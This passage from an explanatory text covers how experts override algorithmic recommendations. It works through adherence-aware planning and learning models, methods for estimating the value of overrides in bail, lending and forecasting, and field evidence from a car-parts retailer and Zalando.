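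In the five-state example with a worthless State 5, the values can be calculated backward from the end. State 4 is worth 2 and State 5 is worth 0. State 3 is worth 1 because the advice and the expert's habit now both lead to State 4. State 2 is worth $0.1 + \theta$, where $\theta$ is the adherence rate. The designer should therefore recommend State 2 only if adherence is above 90%, which makes it worth more than State 3. Below that, the best advice is to go to State 3, as the expert always has.

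This calculation is no harder than ordinary planning. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that it means solving a standard Markov decision process with altered rewards and transition probabilities, and that one fixed recommendation per state is enough. The resulting advice can never leave the system worse than the expert alone, because the algorithm can always recommend what the expert would do anyway. The best advice stays the same over a range of adherence levels, then changes abruptly.

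The best achievable return also never falls as adherence rises, but getting experts to comply more is only sure to help if the designer updates the advice as adherence changes. With the original advice, raising adherence from 10% to 40% would cut the return from 0.415 to 0.28.

The advice that is optimal for a coin-flipping expert, who follows it with probability $\theta$, is also optimal in two other cases. In the first, adherence fluctuates randomly around an average of $\theta$, independently from one step to the next. In the second, a hostile expert follows the advice with probability at least $\theta$ in each state but otherwise chooses when to comply so as to do the most harm. If the advice is optimal, this expert does the most harm by complying exactly $\theta$ of the time, as the coin-flipping expert does. But poor advice can do worse with a hostile expert than with a coin-flipping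 one.

The hostile version is useful when the exact adherence level is unknown. If adherence lies somewhere in a range, the safe choice is to plan for the bottom of that range. In the five-state example, a designer who believes adherence is 95% when it is really 85% will recommend State 2 and get a return of 0.479, below the expert's 0.5. A designer who believes it is 85% when it is really 95% will recommend State 3 and get 0.5, giving up a possible gain of 0.024 but doing no worse than the expert alone.

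### What the simulations found

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tried the method on two simulated problems with a discount factor of 0.99. In one, an operator decides at each step whether to repair a machine that wears out through eight conditions, the last of which is broken. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient who moves among five levels of health and may die. Higher doses protect the patient better but earn a smaller reward because they are more invasive. The best policy under full adherence gives low doses in the two healthiest states and high doses in the other three.

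| Problem | Expert's habit | Largest loss from ignoring overrides | Adherence above which ordinary advice is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repairs | 13.34% | 88% |
| Machine | Repairs only after a breakdown | 4.01% | Within 0.5% of best above 35% |
| Dosing | Always low | 6.52% | 82% |
| Dosing | Always medium | 0.97% | 51% |
| Dosing | Always high | Near 0 | 20% |

These losses are measured against the best advice for the same adherence level, so they don't by themselves show that a system did worse than the expert alone. But they show how much the results depend on the expert's habits. A doctor who reverts to high doses already gives sick patients the dose the algorithm recommends, and the overrides lose a little reward on healthy ones. A doctor who reverts to low doses undertreats the patients most likely to die. Two hospitals with the same algorithm and override rate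 could therefore need different advice.

### Learning adherence from experience

To use the recursion, the designer must know the adherence level and how the system responds to each action. Faros and colleagues removed both requirements with a version of *Q-learning*, a method that learns the value $Q(x,u)$ of taking action $u$ in state $x$ by trial and error. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of adherence, which is just the share of occasions so far on which the expert did as recommended. After $n$ observations, the next one updates it to

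$$\theta_{n+1} = \frac{n\,\theta_n + y_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

where $y_{n+1}$ is 1 if the expert followed the recommendation and 0 otherwise. When an action $u$ leads to reward $r$ and a new state $x'$, the algorithm moves $Q(x,u)$ part of the way toward

$$r + \lambda\Big[\theta \max_{u'} Q(x',u') + (1-\theta)\,Q(x',b(x'))\Big]$$

where $b(x')$ is the expert's habitual action in the new state. Ordinary Q-learning uses only the first term in the brackets, as if the expert would always do the best thing next.

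Faros and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the correct values and simulated two problems. In the first, a shop owner holds up to 100 units of each item and faces random demand. The owner usually orders a fixed amount whenever stock falls below a threshold, and the reward is sales income minus the costs of ordering and holding stock. The second is the machine problem above, with an operator who repairs only after a breakdown. At 70% adherence, the new algorithm earned a higher average reward in both problems than either ordinary Q-learning or the expert alone. It was only slightly better than the expert alone at adherence levels up to 50%, and clearly better than both alternatives at higher levels. The proof requires the learning steps to shrink over time, but the simulations used a learning rate of 0.9, so the simulated convergence does not quite illustrate the theorem.

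Adherence is also harder to measure than the formula implies, because an expert acting from habit can appear to be following the advice. Suppose an expert follows the advice 70% of the time and otherwise acts from habit, and half of all recommendations match the habit. The expert's action will then agree with the advice 85% of the time. A designer who counts every agreement as adherence will overestimate it, which is the more dangerous error.

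*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets adherence vary with the state and the recommended action, and lets the algorithm withhold advice, in which case the human follows habit. A small penalty for each piece of advice restricts the algorithm to advice that is worth the interruption. It gives none when the human is already doing well, or is doing badly but is unlikely to listen. In the setting where only adherence is unknown, the learning algorithm starts by assuming that the human will follow all advice, then revises this downward. This makes learning efficient, but the first users get advice that doesn't account for overrides.

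### Where the assumptions are weakest

The five-state example shows why it is risky to assume that the baseline is known. The expert alone never visits State 2, so historical records don't show what the expert would do there, and the right recommendation depends on it. Faros and colleagues argue that one can learn the baseline by watching the expert for long enough, but watching longer doesn't help with a state the expert never reaches. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest the more cautious approach of planning for the worst baseline in a plausible set. In the example, this means assuming that the expert would go from State 2 to State 5, and so recommending the new treatment only if adherence is above 90%. If the expert would in fact have handled State 2 well, the patient misses out on a better treatment.

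If the expert were trained to go from State 2 to State 4, the repaired advice would beat the expert alone at every adherence level, with a return of $0.5 + 0.05\,\theta$. At 50% adherence, the return would be 0.525, compared with 0.4 before the training. Within the model, teaching experts what to do after following a recommendation can therefore be worth more than persuading them to follow more recommendations.

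The model also assumes that overrides are unrelated to anything the expert knows and the algorithm doesn't. A doctor who overrides 10% of recommendations at random and one who overrides the 10% that are wrong have the same $\theta$, so the designer would give both the same advice. For the second doctor, this advice may be too cautious. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) models a much more complicated human, whose hidden internal state includes things like self-confidence and openness to advice. But it also assumes that the human never has more information than the AI, on the grounds that the AI can take in so much data.

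Some newer work drops this assumption. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) lets outcomes and responses to recommendations vary by case, so overrides can be more common where they help. It separates the value of a recommendation policy in the current workflow, overrides included, from the value of the treatments themselves. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) considers sequences of decisions in which doctors notice visual and auditory cues that the algorithm doesn't receive. It seeks a rule that is guaranteed to outperform the human decision makers. The algorithm could use doctors' stated intentions as an input, but the paper warns that people have little reason to think hard about a choice they can't enforce.

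The assumption that adherence is stable is also doubtful, because the advice itself can change how often people follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge this, but expect that a full model of how trust and advice affect each other would be intractable for problems with many stages. Others have tried narrower models, mostly for patients and workers who receive advice about their own health. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), burdensome recommendations can reduce a patient's capacity to adhere, and success can increase it. The recommendation with the best immediate effect may be a poor choice if it makes the patient less likely to follow the next one. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), workers who trust the system more are more likely to follow a message such as "seek shade for 10 minutes", and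 the system controls how readily and how often it sends one.

The effective policy also does not cover advice that people follow partway, since it allows only the recommended action or the old habit. Ma and colleagues' model includes such cases, as when a driver receives a target acceleration and accelerates at close to that rate.

### Evidence from people

The results of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet and of Faros and colleagues come from theorems and simulations, in which the simulated expert behaves as the model assumes. No real doctor or shop owner received the recommendations. A convincing field test would compare ordinary and adherence-aware recommendations over whole sequences of decisions. It would also need a group that receives no recommendations, to show whether the ordinary ones leave experts worse off than deciding alone.

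The pricing experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* produced a similar pattern with real people, although it was not designed to test the model. It paired 300 participants as rival firms selling the same product. Customers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm, so the two firms together earned most if both charged 4. The algorithm charged 4 as long as both firms had done so in the previous round. If either firm undercut, the algorithm dropped its price to 1, then returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1.

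When both firms handed over all their pricing, the price was always 4. Participants with no algorithm averaged 2.77. Those who could get recommendations and override them averaged about 2.21, so as a group they earned less than people with no algorithm and far less than pairs who let it decide everything. In the first of the five games, they started at higher prices than people without the algorithm, but their prices dropped sharply in the second round. The gap in starting prices had largely closed by the last game. The researchers' explanation resembles the trap in State 2: early undercutting triggered the recommendation to punish, which participants tended to follow, but they often ignored the later recommendation to return to 4.

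The parallel is loose because participants chose whether to use the algorithm, and in roughly a third of the markets where overriding was possible, at least one firm went without it. Undercutting a rival also raises a firm's profit for one round, so some overrides were attempts to gain at the other firm's expense rather than lapses into habit. The low prices were bad only for the firms, since customers paid less.

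## How the effect of overrides is measured

When an expert overrides a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened if the expert had followed it, so researchers have to estimate that outcome from other cases. Simply comparing overridden cases with those where experts followed the algorithm can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

Suppose a planner at a retailer receives recommended order quantities for 1,000 products. The planner accepts 900 of them and overrides 100, mostly for products affected by unusual events, such as a rival's recall or a local festival.

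| Products | Average profit under the recommendation | Average profit under the planner's quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary ones | 50 dollars | – |
| 100 unusual ones | 10 dollars (never seen) | 30 dollars |

The company's records show a profit of 30 dollars on overridden products and 50 on the rest, so the overrides seem to lose 20 dollars each. In fact they gain 20 each, because the unusual products would have done badly under the recommendation:

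$$\underbrace{30-50}_{\text{in the records}} = \underbrace{(30-10)}_{\text{value of an override}} + \underbrace{(10-50)}_{\text{difference between products}}$$

The bias would run the other way if the planner mostly overrode recommendations for best sellers.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that defendants whom bail judges released against an algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested or miss court than defendants released in line with it. This doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes, because the algorithm had already rated these defendants as riskier. Adjusting for recorded differences such as age and prior arrests would help, but it can't remove the effect of information that the judges had and the data don't include.

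### Blocking some overrides at random

The most direct solution is to collect the overrides that experts want to make and let only a random half go through. If a coin flip blocks 50 of the planner's 100 overrides, the blocked products show how much profit the recommendations make on the kind of product the planner overrides. Profit would average about 30 dollars per product in the half that went through and 10 dollars in the blocked half, so an override adds about 20 dollars on average. Because the planner overrides 10% of recommendations, the system effect of discretion is a gain of about 2 dollars per product, averaged over all products. The car-parts experiment and a pricing experiment at the online fashion retailer Zalando used this design.

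The comparison also works within a single type of product, but it needs many overrides. If profits per product have a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the difference in average profit between two groups of 50 products has a standard error of 20 dollars, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the real one. With 800 products in each group, the standard error falls to 5 dollars.

Experts may also change their behavior once they know that overrides are blocked at random. A planner who expects half of all requests to fail may stop proposing small changes, and the experiment then measures the value of a different set of overrides from the usual one. Some experts will get around the block, as physicians in the kidney trial got around an alert by ordering the drug another way. A hospital also could not randomly block a doctor's objection to a drug that the patient is allergic to.

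Even a perfect experiment of this kind misses over-reliance, because it tests only the overrides that experts propose.

### Randomizing the right to override

To test whether experts should be allowed to override recommendations at all, a company can make the recommendations binding for a random selection of experts or cases. The difference in average outcomes between the binding and non-binding groups is the system effect of discretion. It includes effects that a study of individual overrides would leave out, such as the time experts spend reviewing recommendations they end up accepting. Field experiments on a credit slider in lending and on smart vending machines use this design.

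The same data can also show the average effect on the overridden cases. Suppose profit averages 100 dollars per loan application when recommendations are binding and 98 when officers may override, and that officers with this right override 10% of recommendations. If discretion affects profit only through overrides, the whole loss comes from that 10%, and the average override lost

$$\frac{100-98}{0.10} = 20 \text{ dollars}$$

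This is an *instrumental variables* estimate. The random assignment is the instrument because it changes how often officers override but affects profit in no other way. If the binding rule allows exceptions and officers still override 2% of recommendations under it, the denominator falls to 0.08 and the estimated loss rises to 25 dollars. The estimate then applies only to applications that officers would override if given the right to, but not under the binding rule.

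The 20-dollar estimate rests on a weak assumption, that the right to override affects results only through overrides. An officer with that right may also read every file more closely and catch a fraud, or take so long that good borrowers go elsewhere. The 2-dollar loss would still be a fair estimate of the policy's effect, but the 20 dollars would no longer be the value of an override.

Researchers must also choose whether to randomize cases or experts. If a loan officer's right to override changes from one application to the next, habits formed under one rule may affect decisions under the other, making the two rules harder to compare. Assigning each officer to one rule avoids this, but if officers differ a lot, the effective sample size of a trial with ten officers can be closer to ten than to the thousands of applications they decide.

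### Outcomes that appear either way

The effect of an override is easier to measure in forecasting, where no experiment is needed. If an algorithm predicts demand of 100 units, a planner raises the forecast to 130 and customers want 120, the override reduced the error from 20 units to 10. The same is true of the student grades in Meehl's studies, which could be observed regardless of what anyone had predicted.

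Comparing each forecast with the recorded outcome works only if the decision doesn't affect the outcome or how people record it. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 130 units and the planner cuts this to 100, so the store stocks 100. Customers want 125 but can buy only 100. The sales records make the planner's forecast look perfect and the algorithm's look 30 too high, although the planner was off by 25 and the algorithm by 5. A high forecast can also come true because the company advertises the product to match it. And a more accurate forecast doesn't always mean more profit, since running out of a product may cost far more than having some left over.

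### Selective labels

Outcomes are harder to observe in lending, because a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if someone approves the loan. The expert's decisions therefore determine which outcomes can be observed, a difficulty that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a gap in the evidence encountered while advising a microlending company as a graduate student. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that the algorithm would have declined, but there were no such records when the officer declined a loan that the algorithm would have approved, because no loan was made. Repayment records can therefore be used to evaluate only the overrides that approve a loan.

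It is tempting to fill the gap with the repayment records of similar borrowers. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. After talking to them, an officer approves the 60 who seem to have secure jobs, and 5% of them default. If 30% of the other 40 would have defaulted, an algorithm that approves all 100 should expect a default rate of

$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 15\%$$

A prediction based only on approved borrowers, whose repayment can be observed, would be 5%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which data on these borrowers are enough. Among applicants with the same recorded data, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. If the officer knows more than the file contains, the data generally give only a range of possible answers.

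### Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

Many courts and lenders assign cases roughly at random, so each judge or loan officer sees a similar mix of people. Some approve far more than others do, so their records include outcomes for the kinds of people stricter colleagues reject.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between decision-makers in a method called *contraction*. Suppose the most lenient loan officer approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, while a strict one approves 700 of another 1,000, of whom 56 default. The analyst removes the 200 borrowers that the algorithm rates as riskiest from the lenient officer's 900 and counts the defaults among the remaining 700. If there are 42, the algorithm has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. When the officers have seen the algorithm's advice, this compares the human-algorithm team with the algorithm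 alone.

Contraction can't evaluate an algorithm that approves more than 90% of applicants, because no officer in the example approves that many. It also leaves out the 100 applicants whom the lenient officer declined, although an algorithm choosing from all 1,000 might have approved some of them. And the result depends heavily on one officer's cases, which may be few.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied similar reasoning to lenient and strict bail judges. The difference in misconduct between the two groups shows how much the strict judges prevent by detaining additional people. An algorithm can choose the same number of additional people to detain from those the lenient judges released, and the records of the people it chooses show how much misconduct their detention would have prevented. The method works only for additional detentions,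 because a researcher cannot simulate releasing someone whom a judge detained.

### Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues developed a method that also covers people whom judges detained. They studied 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system based on age, criminal record, current charges and legal status. It recommended detaining the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk score for new crime, and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

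A judge may override because they want fewer people in jail or because they think the algorithm has misjudged a particular person. To separate the two, the researchers took each judge's misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested. They compared it with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants:

$$g_j = M_j - M_j^{\text{alg}}$$

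A judge who releases more people than the algorithm advises, but ranks them by risk in the same order, scores zero. A positive score means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

The records show each judge's misconduct rate $M_j$, but not the rate under the algorithm, because judges detained some people whom it would have released. If one judge had released everyone below a given risk score, the missing rate could be calculated from that judge's cases. Without such a judge, the researchers took all defendants below the score, plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share released, and extended a straight line to the point where a judge would release everyone. The line reached 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating this for many scores gave the misconduct rate under the algorithm at every release rate that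 the judges used. The researchers also adjusted for the shifts that judges worked and for chance variation in each judge's results.

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than under the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and 10% did better. The version in the *Review of Economic Studies* (2025) reports the same percentages.

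The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This result is much less certain because it depends on the difference between the misconduct rate of released defendants, 15.9%, and the rate estimated for all defendants, 14.7%, which has a standard error of 1 point. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. If the estimate for all defendants were one standard error higher, the implied rate for detained people would be about 15%, almost the same as for those released.

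The 90% figure was less sensitive to the choice of method. It was at least 87% when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants. It was 91% when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 95% when they compared judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Without the chance assignment of cases, they would have had to allow for anything from none to all of the detained defendants offending, which gives a range of 0 to 98%.

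#### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues labeled a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous, since a judge who probably did worse could still qualify. Even so, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the others were 3.5 points above it. The differences also persisted. A judge whose rate was 1 point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases tended to be about 0.7 points above it in the second half.

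High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for similar-looking defendants. Experience, politics, gender and race didn't predict whether a judge was high-skill, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be.

The difference seems to come from private information. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. Both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model imitating them, so whatever else they took into account was useful, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

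Low-skill judges were less willing to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted much misconduct. They also set monetary bail 10 percentage points more often, while high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and high-skill judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

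Low-skill judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After a hearing for an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that the low-skill judges' rate was down by about 12 points in the second shift after the event, before it recovered.

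The study assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, the only goal the law allowed them. A judge who released single parents for their children's sake would look unskilled. The study can't rule out every such motive, but at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. The method would be harder to use for criminal sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several goals.

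### Randomizing the advice

Other researchers randomize whether the expert sees a recommendation. This shows whether people decide better with the algorithm than without it, and can also narrow the range of estimates for how well the algorithm would do alone. It doesn't measure the system effect of discretion, because experts are free to decide whether or not they see the recommendation.

The trial with bail judges in Dane County used this design. Imai and colleagues analyzed it in 2023 by considering how each arrestee would behave under each possible decision. Only one of these behaviors can be observed, so their method needs additional assumptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues later simplified the problem by asking only how each arrestee would behave if released without cash bail.

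Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 loan applications into two groups of 1,000 and shows officers a recommendation in only one group. Because the division is random, about the same number of applicants in each group should be people who would repay if given a loan. Call this unknown number $G$.

| Group | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Wrongly declined | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
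| No recommendation | 540 | 60 | $G - 540$ | $G - 480$ |
| Recommendation | 590 | 60 | $G - 590$ | $G - 530$ |

Nobody can calculate either total, but $G$ cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so we can calculate that the recommendation prevented 50 errors even though the outcomes of all the declined loans are missing. D'Amour points out that this is equivalent to combining changes in the approval rate and the default rate, which lenders already track. But the new method makes explicit how much weight each type of error gets, which matters because a default hurts the lender while a wrongly declined loan mainly hurts the applicant.

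The results of using the algorithm alone can only be given as a range, because some outcomes are unknown. In 162 of the 232 overrides in Dane County, judges released someone for whom the formula recommended cash bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 70, judges required cash bail when the formula recommended release, so it is unclear what would have happened if they had followed it. Even if the judges were wrong about all 70, they would have made fewer errors than the formula if at least 117 of the 162 people they released had caused no trouble. The range was informative because the formula was usually stricter than the judges, which left few outcomes unknown.

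Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range further by combining both groups in the trial. Suppose the lender's algorithm would approve 700 of every 1,000 applicants. Among these 700, cautious officers approved 500 who repaid and 20 who defaulted. Among 700 similar applicants, generous officers approved 480 who repaid and 80 who defaulted. Each 700 must therefore include at least 500 who would repay and at least 80 who would default. That leaves 120 whose outcome is unknown, compared with 140 if only the generous officers' records were used.

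In Dane County the judges did better than the algorithm, while in the mid-Atlantic city most did worse. The two studies differ in how they measured this, as well as in place and formula. In cases where the Dane County judges saw the formula's advice, it recommended cash bail 35% of the time and they required it 26% of the time. A stricter rule can require bail needlessly more often even if it ranks people's risks perfectly well. The Dane County judges may therefore have been better than the formula at deciding how many people to release without being better at deciding which ones. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of strictness by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, found only limited evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions.

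Researchers often check their methods on simulated data because real records never show what would have happened under a different decision. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) took data in which every outcome was known and randomly assigned the cases to ten simulated decision makers, such as loan officers. Their choices depended partly on hidden information and determined which outcomes were available to the learning methods. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who responded more strongly to alerts from a more precise model. Such checks show that a method works if real experts behave like the simulated ones.

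### Testing whether experts know something the algorithm doesn't

Researchers can sometimes detect an expert's private information without estimating the value of any override. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposed a test that pairs cases with the same recorded data and swaps the expert's predictions within each pair. If the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded data, the swaps should not change accuracy on average.

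Suppose a lender finds ten pairs of borrowers with identical files, in which one repaid and the other defaulted. Before making the loans, an officer predicted which borrower in each pair was safer, and was right about nine of the ten. An officer with no additional information would do at least that well only about 1% of the time:

$$\frac{10+1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.011$$

Identical files are rare, so researchers have to pair similar cases, and the expert may be responding to the remaining differences in the data. The test also requires the outcomes of both cases in a pair, so selective labels are again a problem.

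An expert can pass the test and still make worse decisions than the algorithm. Alur and colleagues applied it to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. These decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. Such experts may use the recorded data so poorly that their errors outweigh the benefit of their extra knowledge. Passing the test is therefore a reason to look for a way to combine the expert's knowledge with the algorithm, but it doesn't justify letting the expert override the algorithm freely.

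Private information can also fail to show up in overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model experts who fear being blamed for a mistake made against an algorithm's advice. Suppose detaining someone needlessly costs 1 and releasing someone who then offends costs 4. A judge should release anyone whose risk is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+4} = 20\%$$

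If the judge also expects a personal penalty of 5 whenever someone released against the algorithm's advice offends, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. The judge will then detain someone whose risk they put at 15%, whom they would have released without a recommendation. Because the judge overrides the algorithm only in the safest cases, the few remaining overrides may look excellent on average even though many other good ones never happen.

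### Repeated exposure and the score on the screen

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to separate the ways in which experts change as they use a tool. Suppose that, at the end of a six-month trial, doctors make the following shares of diagnoses correctly:

| Doctor's experience of the tool | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Uses it for the first time | 78% |
| Has used it throughout | 74% |
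| Used it throughout, then loses it | 66% |

The *immediate effect* is a gain of 8 points, and the *habituation effect* is a loss of 4 as doctors grow used to the tool. These add up to the *global effect*, a gain of 4. The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have lost the tool with those who never had it. A loss of 4 points here would suggest that the tool has weakened the doctors' own skills.

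Many trials instead show each doctor the tool for a random selection of patients. The doctor's other cases then don't show how someone who has never used the tool would perform. If occasional use lowered accuracy without the tool to 68%, and accuracy with it was 76%, the measured gain would be 8 points, twice the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some doctors the tool throughout and others not at all, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. Their design randomizes access to advice, but the same schedule could randomize the right to override. The design needs enough doctors to fill all the groups. The Dane County trial randomized by case. Imai and colleagues found no sign that one case affected the next, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

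Researchers can also test whether experts respond to the algorithm's output at all. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models with similar accuracy to predict admission, and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. Because neither model was known to be inferior, this avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a worse score. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. A more favorable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores differed substantially.

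The admissions scores were only a rough signal, though, and came with no recommended decision. Explicit recommendations seem to have more influence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Angelova and colleagues found that release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

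The designs need different data and answer different questions:

| Design | Data needed | Quantity estimated | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block proposed overrides at random | Proposed overrides and the outcomes of all of them | Average value of an override | Experts change what they propose |
| Randomize the right to override | Outcomes with and without discretion | System effect of discretion, and the value of an override if discretion works only through overrides | Discretion also changes effort or speed |
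| Score overrides against later outcomes | Recommendations, decisions, and outcomes that appear either way | Accuracy gained or lost per override | The decision affects the outcome or its record |
| Contraction | Cases assigned by chance, including many to a lenient decision maker | Algorithm's failure rate at stricter approval rates | Too few lenient decisions |
| Extrapolate across decision makers | Cases assigned by chance to many people who differ in leniency | Expert's accuracy compared with the algorithm's at the same release rate | A wrong extrapolation, or experts with other goals |
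| Randomize whether experts see the advice | Decisions and visible outcomes with and without advice | Change in errors due to the advice, and a range for the algorithm alone | Experience carries over between cases |
| Stagger when experts gain and lose the tool | Repeated decisions by many experts | Immediate, habituation, skilling and global effects | Too few experts in each group |
| Swap predictions between matched cases | Pairs with similar recorded data and known outcomes | Whether the expert has private information | Imperfect matches |
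| Randomize which of two scores experts see | Two similarly accurate models that often disagree | Effect of the score on the decision | No evidence on which decisions are better |

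## Overrides in operations: stock, forecasts and prices

The American car-parts retailer described earlier tested its buyers' overrides by ignoring some of them at random. When its tool flagged a slow-selling part for removal in at least 30 stores, the company picked about 15% of those stores at random and followed the tool there, whatever the buyer wanted. In the other 85%, the buyer's decision stood, so the same part could stay in some stores and be removed from others.

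The trial lasted 12 months and, according to George Mason University, involved more than 30,000 products. The main comparison covered only the 4,397 products that the tool flagged in enough stores, but these still gave over 540,000 combinations of product and store.

Kesavan and Kushwaha found that profitability was 5.77% lower where the buyers' overrides stood. Both this figure and the buyers' override rate of 71.24% apply only to parts the tool flagged, so they don't cover the stores' other sales, including slow sellers the tool failed to flag.

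For growth-stage parts, which are new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. Both results can be true because the vast majority of the parts were in the mature or declining stages. Suppose growth-stage parts would earn 10% of the profit on flagged parts if every store followed the tool, and let $x$ be the effect of overrides on the other 90%. Then

$$0.10 \times 23\% + 0.90 \times x = -5.77\%$$

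and $x$ is about −9%. With these shares, a rule that allowed overrides only for growth-stage parts would raise profit by 2.3% instead of lowering it by 5.77%. The same buyers would be making the same judgments, but the company would act only on those about new parts, which have little sales history for the tool to use.

The growth-stage gain is also more robust than the overall loss. The company puts the yearly cost of holding a part in stock at 25% of the part's cost. If the true figure is 30%, the overall loss is significant only at the 10% level, while the growth-stage gain remains significant at the 1% level.

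### Discounts at Zalando

People override far fewer recommendations at Zalando, the online fashion retailer. An algorithm chooses a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country, based on weekly forecasts of demand at 15 discount levels. That discount takes effect unless a category manager, responsible for a group of products such as men's outdoor sportswear, proposes a deeper one. Other managers approve these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only the overall level of discounting.

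*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue, but only 7% of profit. This doesn't show that the overrides were bad, because managers may override prices on products that are already selling poorly.

One weakness of the managers' discounts is that they are the same in every country, while the algorithm can set a different discount in each. If a coat costs Zalando 60 euros, a discount that lowers its price from 100 euros to 80 halves the gross profit on each sale, from 40 euros to 20.

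| Country | Profit at 100 euros | Profit at 80 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4,000 (100 sold) | 2,600 (130 sold) |
| Poland | 400 (10 sold) | 1,600 (80 sold) |
| Both | 4,400 | 4,200 |

A manager who looks at the results in Poland will see profit quadruple after the discount, but the company loses 200 euros overall. Discounting the coat only in Poland would earn 5,600 euros. Managers use uniform discounts because they have too many products and markets to set each price separately.

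#### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

To limit the risk to the business, Zalando began with overrides that it expected to do badly. For each proposed override, the company used its existing forecasts to predict the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. It ranked the overrides by this difference and kept the bottom half for the experiment, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries.

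Zalando then blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products and applied them for the other groups. Grouping similar products reduced the risk that customers would switch from a boot whose price had risen to a nearly identical one in the comparison group. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change what they proposed.

Over 15 days, blocking the overrides raised prices on these items by 30%. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. That last number is a relative measure:

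$$\frac{\text{profit with overrides blocked} - \text{profit with overrides}}{|\text{profit with overrides}|}$$

The denominator is an absolute value because profit can be negative. A rise of 237% would turn an average profit of 1 euro per item under the overrides into 3.37 euros, and a loss of 1 euro into a profit of 1.37 euros. When the starting profit is close to zero, the percentage can be huge even if little money is involved.

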